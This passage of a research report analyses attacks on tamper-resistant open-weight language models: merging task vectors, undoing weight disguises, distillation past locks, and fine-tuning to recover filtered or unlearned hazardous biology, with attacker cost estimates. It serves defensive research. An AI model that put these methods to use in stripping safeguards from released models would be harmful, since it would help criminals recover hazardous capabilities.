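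If an attacker trains a layer to connect a defended model's early layers to an undefended model's later ones, the gradient for that layer passes only through undefended layers. Inflated or flattened weights in the defended part then can't destabilize the gradient in the usual way. In the opposite order, the gradient passes through the defended layers, and the defense may still interfere. This is also an inference, since researchers developed this technique, called stitching, to measure how similar two networks are, not to attack safeguards.

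Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found in *Model Stitching* that joining layers from two networks is a dubious way to measure the networks' similarity. They could connect a late layer of one small image network to a much earlier layer of another and still get high accuracy. They suspect that the joining layer finds features that differ from those the second network normally receives but lead to similar answers. The difference wouldn't matter to an attacker, but the result covers only image classification.

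### A shared ancestor, matching coordinates and small differences

Adding weights makes sense only if the same position means the same thing in both models. Take a network that computes

max(0, a₁x) + max(0, a₂x)

With (a₁, a₂) = (1, −1), the network outputs the absolute value of x. With (−1, 1) it does the same, because the two units have traded places. Averaging the two networks gives (0, 0), which outputs 0 for every input. Swapping the units of one network before averaging gives a network that still outputs the absolute value of x.

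Two models fine-tuned from the same ancestor usually keep its order, so their positions match. Ilharco and colleagues experimented only on models with a shared ancestor, and their method also requires the models to have the same architecture. Many models meet these conditions. By 2022, Hugging Face's public collection held more than 3,000 models fine-tuned from the same version of BERT.

The differences also need to be small. When Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned with larger learning rates, the combined model lost accuracy faster than the individual models did. They suggest that this may explain some uneven results with task vectors from other people's models. For instance, when they added the most helpful task vector from 427 compatible public models to each of four fine-tuned text classifiers, average accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 78.6%.

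A defended model can fail these conditions even if it has the right ancestor. Suppose the ancestor outputs a·b·x with a = b = 1, and fine-tuning an undefended copy raises a to 1.5, so the task vector is (0.5, 0). The developer releases a defended version rescaled to a = 1,000 and b = 0.001, which gives the same outputs as the ancestor. Adding the task vector to it makes a·b equal 1,000.5 × 0.001, or 1.0005, so the output barely changes. If fine-tuning had instead raised b to 1.5, adding that task vector would make a·b equal 1,000 × 0.501, or 501, and ruin the model.

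### Correcting a mismatch

Some developers change their models' coordinates to stop others from merging the models and taking their skills without permission. *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (2025) describes an earlier method that reorders some units and rescales others, which moves a model away from related models in weight space. MergeLock, the method in *Model Unmerging* (2025), mixes the attention weights with secret matrices.

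Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*, found that an attacker can undo most changes made to disguise a model's weights if the model's ancestor is public. The task vector, which is the change fine-tuning makes to the weights, is typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the weights themselves. A disguised model therefore still resembles its ancestor under the same disguise, and comparing the model with the public ancestor reveals most of the disguise.

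The table shows results for a version of CLIP. In each case Guo and colleagues merged one protected model with seven unprotected ones and measured accuracy on the protected model's task, averaged over eight tasks.

| Protection | What it does | Merged without correction | Merged after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 67.2% | |
| MergeLock | mixes the attention weights | 5.1% | 66.4% |
| MergeBarrier | also changes how other layers compute | 29.3% | 60.8% |
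| MergeGuard | spreads the task's changes across the weights during fine-tuning | 34.0% | 50.6% |
| ARF | moves the attention weights away from the ancestor, then mixes them | 4.6% | 27.4% |

They also proved that the error left in the attention weights is no larger than the task vector. That guarantee is weak, because a correction that returned the plain ancestor, without any of the skill, would also satisfy it. The accuracies are much better evidence that the skill survives.

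ARF is Guo and colleagues' own defense. It moves the attention weights away from their pretrained values by about 5% of the weights' original size. On its own, the protected model scores 88.1% instead of 88.8%. But they tested ARF against the same correction as before, and an attacker who knew about ARF might find a better correction.

In this contest, the attacker wants to take a skill out of a protected model, whereas someone tampering with a safeguard wants to put one in. Both need the coordinates to match, so the results probably carry over to tampering. That would mean an attacker could undo a rescaling when the release is close to a public ancestor, but would find it harder when the release has moved far away. The safeguards in this report were not built to stop merging, so a developer who wanted that effect would have to test for it.

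*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that an unlearned model resists relearning better when its changes fall mainly on the weights that matter for the unwanted knowledge. Moving far from the ancestor may therefore not help against ordinary fine-tuning. Concentrating the changes in this way could also leave most of the model close to its ancestor, which would make it easier to merge.

Averaging an unlearned model's weights with the original's may also restore more or less of the lost ability than the proportions suggest, so an equal mix need not restore half of it. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, studied paths through weight space along which a model keeps working, and found that unlearning does not progress evenly from the original model to the unlearned one.

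### Models with no undefended ancestor

A developer can also build the defense into pretraining, and so never need to train an undefended version that could leak or supply a task vector. *DETER* (2026) suppresses a subject during pretraining, in addition to filtering out documents about it. In its tests, which used medicine as the subject, fine-tuning the resulting models to learn medicine was substantially harder than fine-tuning models defended by filtering alone or by unlearning after pretraining. The study did not test merging.

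The attacker would then need a task vector from a separately pretrained model. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) notes that task arithmetic usually assumes a shared starting point, and tries to avoid that requirement. One approach is to reorder one model's units to match the other's. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) did this with two independently trained image networks and could then interpolate linearly between their weights without the loss rising. They also built a counterexample, so reordering doesn't always work.

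Some evidence comes from language models. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) moved task vectors between two text encoders with the same design but different pretraining data. The reordered vectors brought good gains on sentiment classification and duplicate-question detection. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) addresses the harder problem of models whose layers differ in width. Moving a hazardous ability between two large, separately trained language models would go much further than any of these results.

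### What an attacker gains from the transfer

An attacker who already has an undefended model of equal ability has no reason to do any of this. In the three-weight example, subtracting the safeguard from the release gives back the pretrained model, which the attacker could have used from the start. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* similarly argues that merging with the base model adds no new risk because the base model is already public. In its tests, scores on WMDP, which measures hazardous knowledge, hardly varied with the mixture, and Qwen's stayed between 60% and 62%.

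The paper goes further and argues that any merge of a base model with its chat version is at least as safe as the base model alone, but that doesn't follow. A base model tends to continue a text rather than answer a request. A merge could keep the chat version's ability to follow instructions but lose some of its refusals, making it more useful to a criminal than either model. The tests of toxic text and multiple-choice knowledge might not show this.

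The transfer matters most when the defended model is much more capable than any undefended one. Suppose a developer takes a public base model that solves 40% of a set of programming problems, trains it privately until it solves 80%, adds a safeguard and releases it. An attacker could train the base model to comply with harmful requests, but that model would solve only 40%. Adding the task vector from that training to the released model might produce a compliant model that solves 80%.

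The training that doubled the score has probably also moved the weights a long way, so transfer is likely to be least reliable where an attacker would gain most. In *Soro*, a merge was still useful after a good deal of further training, so a large change in the weights does not always prevent transfer.

A task vector may need to make only a small change to get a capable model to stop refusing, since brief fine-tuning undoes ordinary refusals. Supplying knowledge that the released model never had is a harder test, and the published experiments provide little evidence about it. The largest CLIP model that Ilharco and colleagues used scored 64.8% on their eight image tasks before fine-tuning and 94.0% after, so its task vectors mostly improved abilities it already had.

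## Distillation into a new model

In distillation, the attacker trains another model, the student, to imitate the outputs of the released model, the teacher. The attacker keeps none of the release's weights, whereas a task vector adds outside weights to them. *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation* (2026) notes that distillation from a larger model is common in the pretraining of small language models.

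In the standard form, teacher and student read the same text, and at every position each gives a probability to every possible next token. The student's loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

loss = sum over tokens of p_teacher × ln(p_teacher / p_student)

The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. Suppose there are three tokens, the teacher gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and an untrained student gives each one third. The loss is about 0.30. The slope of the loss with respect to each of the student's scores is the student's probability minus the teacher's, here −0.37, 0.13 and 0.23, so a training step raises the first score and lowers the other two.

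An attacker who distills a released model trains a student to match its outputs and never computes a gradient through the released model, so it doesn't matter whether that gradient is enormous, zero or misleading. For example, suppose the released model outputs a·b·x with a = 1,000 and b = 0.001, where x is +1 or −1. If the loss is half the squared error, its curvature along b is a million, which makes ordinary training unstable, but the model's output is just x. The attacker can train a student that computes c·x, starting from c = 0, to match that output. With the same loss and a learning rate of 1, one update gives c = 1. The student would take exactly the same step if the released model had a = b = 1.

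Distillation is therefore the clearest case of the argument against such defenses. SpecDef and other methods that act through curvature, gradients or coordinates try to leave the model's outputs unchanged. The student receives only those outputs, so a defense that preserves more of the model's usefulness also leaves it a better teacher.

The same is true of a defense that works through memory instead of curvature. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) introduces DLR-Lock, which replaces some of a language model's blocks with much deeper stacks of thin layers that compute nearly the same function with about as many weights. A computer can discard intermediate results when running the model but has to store them when training it, so the extra depth makes training memory-intensive under any optimizer. A student with ordinary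 blocks avoids this because it lacks the extra depth. DLR-Lock is also designed to keep the model efficient to run, so collecting the teacher's predictions takes little compute.

### Trainability without the hidden ability

A student learns only what the teacher's outputs contain. Suppose a released model computes g × h(x), where h is a complicated function that took a long training run to learn. The developer has set g to 0, so the output is always 0. An attacker who can train the released weights only has to raise g to recover h. A student trained on the outputs learns to output 0 and gets no information about h. The student can be fine-tuned normally, but the attacker has to supply enough examples to teach it h from scratch.

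What an attacker gains from distillation depends on what the developer did before making the model hard to train. If the developer left an ability in open use, the attacker gets a trainable model with that ability. If the developer suppressed the ability first, the new model is trainable but lacks it.

Refusals may not protect a model's knowledge from distillation, because the attacker chooses the text given to the teacher. A chat model may refuse a direct question about a subject and still predict the next word of a textbook on that subject very well. A student trained on those predictions would probably learn the knowledge without the refusals. An unlearned model predicts the textbook badly too, where unlearning has worked.

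One of the researchers behind the experiments described next wrote, in comments on a LessWrong post also titled *distillation robustifies unlearning*, that their results were weak evidence that good behavior would transfer to a student. The researcher also raised the possibility that distillation would pass on the character that a developer's later training selected, but not the others a pretrained model may have learned. This hypothesis applies better to a developer who distills on conversations than to an attacker who leaves them out.

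### Relearning after distillation

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) studied distillation as a defense. They pretrained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, then tried to remove the Korean. They also taught a model with 300 million weights arithmetic, then tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. For comparison, they trained "oracle" models on data without the unwanted material.

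The researchers trained the bilingual model and a randomly initialized network to match the oracle's outputs on both languages, continuing with the bilingual model until the KL divergence was close to zero. They then fine-tuned both on Korean for 500 steps at ten learning rates and, at each point in training, used the result from the learning rate that worked best for the attacker. The bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the other network learned it about as slowly as the oracle. Both models behaved almost exactly like the oracle before fine-tuning, so the difference must come from their weights.

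A developer who wants to remove Korean usually has no oracle, so Lee and colleagues next used unlearned models as teachers. One of their three unlearning methods, MaxEnt, trains the model to give every token the same probability on unwanted text. It raised the model's loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, close to the 12.45 expected from equal probabilities over a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, and hardly changed the loss on English. In arithmetic, MaxEnt cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1%, and on addition and subtraction from 88% to 80%.

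They then distilled each unlearned model into a fresh network of the same design, using the original pretraining text and as many updates as pretraining had taken. The student read Korean text but was trained to match the teacher's predictions rather than the words that came next. The MaxEnt teacher's predictions on this text were nearly uniform, so they carried almost no information about Korean. With all three methods, the students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the material.

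The gain was smallest for RMU in arithmetic. The RMU teacher still solved 7% of multiplication and division problems, and its accuracy on addition and subtraction had fallen to 62%. Lee and colleagues suggest that the result depends on how cleanly the teacher separates the abilities it should keep from those it should lose.

Distilling an unlearned and locked model removes the lock, but it probably also makes the unlearned capability harder to restore than it was in the released model. An attacker who could have trained the released weights directly would have been better off doing so. A developer might therefore unlearn a capability and then lock the model, so that the easiest way past the lock produces a student that has to learn the capability from data.

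The evidence for this comes mainly from small models and subjects with clear boundaries. Korean made up half of the pretraining text, and a model can lose it without losing any English. Hazardous biology, by contrast, is a small part of a much larger subject that the developer wants to keep. A student that learns the rest of biology from its teacher starts closer to the hazardous part than an English-only model is to Korean.

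Lee and colleagues also looked for a cheaper version. Their method, UNDO, starts the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model instead of from random weights:

student's starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

With α = 0 the student is the unlearned model, and with α = β = 1 it is a fresh network. More damage slowed relearning but made the repair take more computation. At the strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as retraining on perfectly filtered data did, with 60–80% of the computation. The initial unlearning needed labels for only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

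The method did less well on a real model, Google's Gemma-2-2B. UNDO made it harder to relearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity, but its MMLU score dropped by nearly 5 points on average, and other defenses had a similar trade-off. Larger values of α did more harm. With α = 0.35, the repaired model scored 37% on MMLU, down from 55% originally, and with α = 0.6 it scored 25%, no better than guessing. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of data they used for distillation, which was 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion that Google had used. In their own small models, an α of 0.6 had required 20–35% of the pretraining data.

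### Releases built to resist distillation

Most defenses against distillation protect closed models, whose owners control what leaves the server. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) changes how the owner samples tokens so that the resulting text is poor training material, but anyone with the weights can sample normally. *RAPID* (2026), a defense for image generators, builds its protection into the generation process, which could help an open model against people who train on its images. *RAPID* does not claim to withstand an attacker who uses the teacher's scores or internal features, and anyone with the weights can read both.

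In *Undistillable Open Language Models with Teacher Scrambling*, Dionicio and colleagues (2025) assume that some other method has already made a model's open weights impossible to modify, and ask whether an attacker could still distill the model. Their method trains the teacher with a loss that scrambles the ranking of its scores while preserving its performance on tasks. For the sentence "The capital of France is", an ordinary teacher might rank "Paris" first, then "Lyon", then "Marseille", with "banana" far below. A student can learn which words are alike from the order after "Paris". A scrambled teacher could keep "Paris" first but put "banana" second, so a student that copied its scores would learn something false.

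Students distilled from a scrambled teacher did worse than models trained with label smoothing, a standard technique that trains on real text and spreads a little of the target probability evenly over the wrong tokens. Label smoothing needs no teacher, so the comparison suggests that an attacker gains nothing by imitating the scrambled teacher's scores.

The defense still seems to assume a particular kind of distillation. An attacker can ignore the scores, have the teacher write answers, and train the student on the text. A teacher that can solve a programming problem has to rank the right tokens first often enough to write the solution, whatever the order below them. Scrambling can make each token less informative, so the student would need more text, but it can't make correct answers useless for training without making them useless to everyone. It therefore would not stop the student from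 learning abilities that the teacher openly uses.

*Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) takes a similar approach, changing the teacher's own weights to make it "undistillable". The altered teachers kept their abilities. For example, on one mathematics test Qwen3-8B scored 62.5% before the change and 65.1% after. But the researchers tuned each teacher against a particular smaller student model, Gemma-3-12B against Gemma-3-1B and Qwen3-8B against Qwen3-0.6B, and an attacker can pick a different student. *Antidistillation Sampling* treats this as a central question, because a defender generally won't know the student's design in advance and has to hope that protection against a stand-in will also work against the real student.

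Attackers can also change how the student learns. *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation* found that, in pretraining, adding noise to the teacher's input while the student read clean text gave about 90% of the improvement from perturbing both. It suggests that noise makes the teacher's unstable details harder to copy. Deliberate scrambling by a defender is not random noise, so this method may not defeat it, but a defense that depends on such details has to be tested against students that ignore them.

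In image recognition, researchers have already proposed a defense against distillation and then studied how to get around it. *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information* (2025) cites a method for making a "nasty teacher", meant to keep student models from learning from it, and a 2022 paper, *Distilling the Undistillable*, about learning from such a teacher anyway.

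### The price of distillation

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, among others, avoid the problem in their work on tamper resistance by excluding attackers who can afford to distill. Sakamoto and colleagues formalize this exclusion by requiring the attacker's budget to be far below the cost of pretraining and the cost of distilling a comparable model. They describe these costs as being of the same order, and state that no defense can withstand an attacker who can afford either.

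The exclusion sets a ceiling on what any lock can achieve. Sakamoto and colleagues measure a lock by a factor κ, the cost of adapting the locked model to a task divided by the cost of adapting the original. An attacker who distills first pays for the distillation and then for ordinary fine-tuning. If the student is as good as the original, then

κ ≤ 1 + (cost of distilling) / (cost of ordinary fine-tuning)

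Suppose fine-tuning costs $30 and distilling costs $140,000. The lock can multiply the attacker's cost by at most about 4,700, which would stop nearly everyone. But one attacker can distill once and share the student, as Sakamoto and colleagues acknowledge. If people use the same student for 1,000 tasks, the average cost per task is less than six times the original $30. Excluding distillation therefore also assumes that nobody who can afford to distill will share the result.

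The $140,000 is a rough estimate for a small model. Lee and colleagues' runs on Gemma-2-2B used 300 million tokens and took about seven hours on one H200 GPU. At that speed, distilling on all 2 trillion tokens would take about 47,000 GPU-hours, or $140,000 at $3 an hour, which a company or a well-funded group could pay. A model with 30 times as many weights would cost about 30 times as much on the same text, or more than $4 million, so the exclusion is far more reasonable for the largest releases than for small ones.

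Lee and colleagues' results on small models support the claim that distillation takes about as much compute as pretraining. A student trained from scratch took as many updates as the original model, and the attacker also has to run the teacher. UNDO saves compute by starting the student from a partly damaged copy of the model, but an attacker trying to escape a lock may not get the same savings, because a partly damaged copy of the released model could keep part of the lock.

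One way for an attacker to reduce the resources needed for distillation is to replace only the locked blocks, training an ordinary block to reproduce each one. Sakamoto and colleagues build DLR-Lock by the reverse procedure, training a locked block to reproduce each ordinary one. They report that when they tested block replacement as an attack, it did not bring the resources needed for adaptation back to a low level, and neither did freezing some of the weights or using low-rank adaptation.

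An attacker can also start from a capable student. *DistillGuard* (2026), which tests defenses for closed models, uses Qwen3-14B as the teacher and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, as the student, because a real attacker would be unlikely to start with an untrained model. Such a student needs to learn only what the teacher does better, which should take far less text than pretraining. If the release is far ahead of every open model, the student has much more to learn, and the amount of text needed rises towards that of pretraining.

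## Removing a capability rather than obstructing its recovery

A defense that only obstructs the recovery of a capability leaves that capability in the model, so the attacker only has to find a training procedure the defense doesn't block. Changing the optimizer, set of coordinates or output layer helps much less if the weights never held the knowledge. A developer might therefore avoid depending on the attacker's choice of procedure by controlling what the model contains instead of how it trains. Filtering the pretraining data is the most direct way to do this, and some unlearning methods try to do it after pretraining.

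### A filter for hazardous biology

O'Brien and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, to search 15,231 papers related to biological threats for scientific terms that rarely occur in general text, which produced a list of 6,178 terms. On a test collection that included ordinary web pages, flagging every document with two or more of these terms caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the flagged documents were relevant. They built two filters from this list. The stricter one discards every flagged document. The weaker one sends flagged documents from the last 50 billion tokens of training to a small classifier and keeps those judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation that training did.

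The effect is hard to measure with WMDP-Bio, because a model can answer many of its questions without any knowledge of biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Three large models shown the four options without the question scored between 50% and 55%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three models guessed correctly. They also built a version that never shows the options together and compares the probability the model assigns to each answer.

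On the reduced multiple-choice test, the strictly filtered model scored 35.4% and the unfiltered model 43.0%. On the version without options, they scored 24.4% and 36.3%, so the filtered model did no better than guessing. The filtered model averaged 55.5% on four general tests, compared with 56.1% for the unfiltered model. However, the filter did not have much to remove, because the researchers trained the unfiltered model only until it reached 50% on the full test. A more capable model might also work out more of the missing material from related knowledge.

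### Attacks on the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains small LoRA modules to push the model's activations on hazardous text away from their original directions. They also tried a version that trains the modules against deliberate disturbances to the activations. They left out TAR because they considered it compute-intensive and delicate. Before any tampering, circuit breaking did about as well as filtering overall, and slightly better on multiple-choice questions.

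The difference appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models. Their attack made two passes through 24,453 papers, including the papers behind the test questions, so the training text was about as relevant as possible. They ran it twice with full fine-tuning and twice with LoRA. The attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or roughly $100 at $3 per GPU-hour. The filtered models were the most resistant in every comparison but one. The ten earlier studies they reviewed had used much shorter attacks, the longest being 3,000 steps with one example per step.

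The exception was an attack that adds optimized numbers to the model's activations. It worked surprisingly well against the filtered models on multiple-choice questions, but not when the options were hidden. O'Brien and colleagues suspect it brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions rather than knowledge of biology.

Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology soon made circuit breaking ineffective but left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged. This is the study's best evidence that filtering removed the knowledge rather than suppressing it.

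### Failures of filtering

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering protected better across the tests than either did alone. But no defense, including the combination, withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then put the abstract in the prompt.

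O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can look up the relevant text can also read it, so the model may add little. But a person who couldn't follow an abstract might gain a good deal from a model that answers questions about it, while a virologist would gain almost nothing.

Filtering also does little against harms that depend on a model's willingness to comply rather than its knowledge. The researchers tested two small chat models from another group, one of which was trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and considerably easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without special knowledge. This fits the results on refusals,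 where a handful of examples was enough to change a model's behavior.

The researchers also went beyond keeping the model ignorant and tried to teach it false biology. They had Claude rewrite the hazardous papers with errors in them, then mixed the results into the last stage of training. This often raised the model's scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect the text made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

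### Filtering single tokens

A filter that works on whole documents has to keep or remove a hazardous sentence together with the harmless text around it. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from short phrases scattered through English pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. The model reads the whole document, but training skips the flagged tokens. A stricter version also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

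One study used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous abilities because the researchers lacked the resources to train models large enough to have them. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology by filtering the pretraining data. With token filtering, their largest models, at 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the pretraining compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both gaps grew with model size. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on other subjects.

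The factor of 7,000 measures the model's ignorance at release. An attacker does not need 7,000 times as much compute to repair it, because the model already reads English and knows biology, and the attacker can train it on medical text alone. In their fine-tuning attacks, Rathi and Radford found token filtering ten times as robust as a leading unlearning method, which is a large advantage but far smaller than 7,000 suggests. They also note that an efficient learner might need only a few mislabeled examples to pick up what the filter was meant to exclude.

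### Mutual information at release

Filtering seems to offer a guarantee that holds whatever procedure the attacker uses. If the weights contain no information about the hazardous documents, an attacker should have to teach the model everything. Rosati and colleagues make this idea precise with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a developer flips a fair coin and trains a model on the result. The mutual information between the coin and the weights is 1 bit if the weights reveal how the coin landed, and zero if they would have been the same either way.

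A perfect filter brings the mutual information between the discarded documents and the weights to zero. But mutual information here measures dependence on those particular documents, and the model can still learn the same skill from related text. Suppose two books each contain a random selection of games that use the Sicilian Defence, and the developer discards one book and trains on the other. The weights contain no information about which games were in the discarded book, yet the model has learned the opening. A real filter would try to catch both books, though it can't remove all the general chess knowledge that makes the opening easy to learn.

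Even when the information is zero, a bound computed from it cannot guarantee that recovery takes more than one update, because the one-weight model that starts at 0 recovers in one.

### Recovery time and training order

Mutual information can also be high in a model that recovers slowly. Rosati and colleagues show this with a model that outputs its single weight. The developer trains it on a sequence of examples, all labeled 0 except the harmful one, whose label Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The loss is half the squared difference between the weight and the label.

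Suppose there are ten examples, the weight starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. The harmful example moves the weight to 0.5Y, and each harmless example after it halves the weight. The attacker then trains on the harmful example alone, with a learning rate of 0.1, until the loss is 0.01 or less.

| Place of the harmful example | Weight at release | Information about Y | Attacker's updates |
|---|---|---|---|
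| Tenth | 0.5Y | 1 bit | 12 |
| Ninth | 0.25Y | 1 bit | 16 |
| First | about 0.001Y | 1 bit | 19 |
| Filtered out | 0 | 0 bits | 19 |

The sign of the weight reveals Y wherever the harmful example comes in the sequence, so the information is always 1 bit. Yet a model that saw the harmful example first takes as long to recover as one that never saw it, because the later examples have hidden the label from anyone who looks only at the size of the output. Differences in recovery time come entirely from the starting point, since the attacker's training cuts the remaining error by the same proportion at every step. This setup also assumes perfect precision. If the developer rounded the weight to two decimals, 0.001Y would become 0 and the information would be lost.

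Rosati and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Pythia-160M. They inserted a fixed block of training on a target task at different points in a long run on general web text, then measured how quickly an attacker could recover the task. Recovery tended to be faster when the block came later. Recovery time dropped sharply near the end of the run for a news-sorting task, and dropped less for a text-generation task. They did not measure the information in these models, so the experiment shows only that order matters. It suggests that hazardous text missed by a developer's filter may do more harm in the last stage of pretraining than near the beginning.

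### Rescaling the filtered model

Rosati and colleagues then tested the models from *Deep Ignorance*. They rescaled the queries and keys, as they had with BERT-Tiny, to make the strictly filtered model learn faster and the unfiltered one learn more slowly, and compared both with the released versions.

They fine-tuned all the weights with plain gradient descent on 1,172 of the 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions, using each question once, which took 293 updates. They held out 100 other questions for testing. The table gives averages over three runs, and the last column gives the median number of updates before accuracy on the training questions first reached 60%.

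| Model | Training questions | New questions | Updates to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

The slowed unfiltered model contains everything the unfiltered model learned about hazardous biology and gives the same answers at release, but it recovered more slowly than the filtered model. Slow recovery therefore doesn't prove that a developer removed anything. The sped-up filtered model shows that part of the filtered model's resistance to this attack came from its coordinates, which an attacker can easily change.

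In their introduction, Rosati and colleagues go much further and call the tamper resistance found by O'Brien and colleagues "simply artifacts of the parameterization". They add that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance once one accounts for parameterization. Later in the paper, they limit the finding to "these runs and budget" and write that "information removal can still be useful". These later statements fit the evidence better.

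The table compares a filtered model that had been rescaled to learn faster with an unfiltered model that had not. The paper defines robust recovery time as the minimum over everything the attacker can do, so a fair test of filtering would rescale both models to learn as fast as possible. The unfiltered model might then pull ahead again. Even without rescaling, it stayed six points ahead on new questions, although the two models did equally well on the questions they had trained on. This would be expected if the unfiltered model knew more biology, but there were only 100 new questions, so the gap amounts to six questions.

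The scores on new questions may also overstate what the filtered model learned. The researchers used the full set of WMDP-Bio questions, including those that models can guess from the answer options alone. The rescaled model's 54.0% is within the range that the three large models reached when they saw only the options. Training on more than a thousand questions from the same test is a good way to learn how its right answers tend to look, so some of the improvement may not come from learning biology. The reduced test that O'Brien and colleagues built would have helped to settle this.

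The attack was also very different from the one the filtered models had withstood. It used one optimizer, one learning rate and 293 updates on test questions, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had used up to 10,000 steps on scientific papers. The original gap between the two models was 25 updates, no longer than the interval at which the researchers measured accuracy, so filtering had little advantage for rescaling to erase. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a rescaled filtered model would also recover faster in the long attack.

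### Unlearning that aims at deletion

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so it can't help a developer who has already trained a model and later decides that some of its knowledge should be removed. Unlearning is the alternative, and the best standard for judging it is a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) notes that unlearned models tend to recover the deleted content when fine-tuned on harmless data, while a retrained model ideally should not.

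In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) tested image classifiers that had to forget particular training images. After unlearning, the classifiers labeled about 50% of those images correctly. Fine-tuning them only on images they were allowed to remember raised their accuracy on the forgotten ones to nearly 100%. A classifier retrained without the forgotten images stayed at 50%, presumably because it could label that many from what it had learned about similar pictures. Many unlearning methods had the same weakness.

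Siddiqui and colleagues found that two properties of an unlearned model's weights predict whether it will resist relearning. These are their distance from the original model's weights and whether the two models are linearly connected, meaning that every mixture of their weights also works well. If an unlearned model is close to the original and linearly connected to it, a short training run can easily take it back. They used these findings to design unlearning methods that resisted relearning better than earlier ones.

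*Distance Is Not Enough* argues that a model's distance from the original can mislead on its own. A developer can move a model a long way by damaging weights that matter only for abilities it should keep, which makes the model worse without making it forget. A large distance could mean that the developer removed what the model knew, or that the developer rescaled it, and an attacker can easily reverse a rescaling.

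Deeb and Roger used a more direct test, which retrains a model on some of the deleted facts and checks whether others come back. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports a better result than theirs for a method called JensUn. On one topic, the unlearned language model answered none of 20 questions correctly, and training it on some of the forgotten facts restored little beyond those facts. Storing its weights at lower precision, which can undo some unlearning, also recovered nothing. This is what one would hope for after deletion, although the test covers a small set of facts rather than a whole field like virology.

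Resistance also varies with the data. *UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with generators retrained without one class of images, and attacked them with 20 examples for 50 updates. On handwritten digits, the unlearned generators recovered less of the forgotten class than the retrained ones, but on celebrity faces, all the unlearned generators recovered more. These results come from a single run. If the digits result holds, missing knowledge cannot explain all of the unlearned generators' resistance, because the retrained generators had never learned the class. Unlearning must also have made the models harder to train, and another procedure might get around that part of the resistance.

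### The attacker's missing data

If a model really lacks some knowledge, what an attacker can make it do depends much more on the data they bring than on the optimizer they choose. Rescaling weights, adding layers, lowering precision and training on unrelated text add none of the missing facts, and a search guided by scores adds only a few kilobytes of information. None of these methods can give the model hazardous knowledge beyond what it can work out from the rest of its training. The main advantage of removing a capability over obstructing its recovery is that removal rules out a wide range of attacks at once, including ones the developer never thought of.

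An attacker can still add the missing knowledge by fine-tuning directly on the missing text, or by using weights or written answers from a model that was never filtered. Rescaling can make these attacks more efficient, because it affects how much a model learns from each update on the new data. The defense therefore still depends on the attacker's procedure, though to a smaller degree.

Filtering the training data of the 6.9-billion-weight models might not stop an attacker with much more data and computation than the failed attack used. That attack used 300 million tokens and about $100 of computation. The strict filter discarded about 8.5% of the documents, which would hold some 47 billion tokens if they were of average length, so the attack used less than 1% of the discarded text. One full training run took about 15,600 GPU-hours, or $47,000 at $3 an hour. By a rough estimate, an attacker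 who had all the discarded text could continue pretraining on it for around $4,000. The result would probably be close to the unfiltered model, though nobody has tested this and a model may learn such text less well at the end of training than in the middle.

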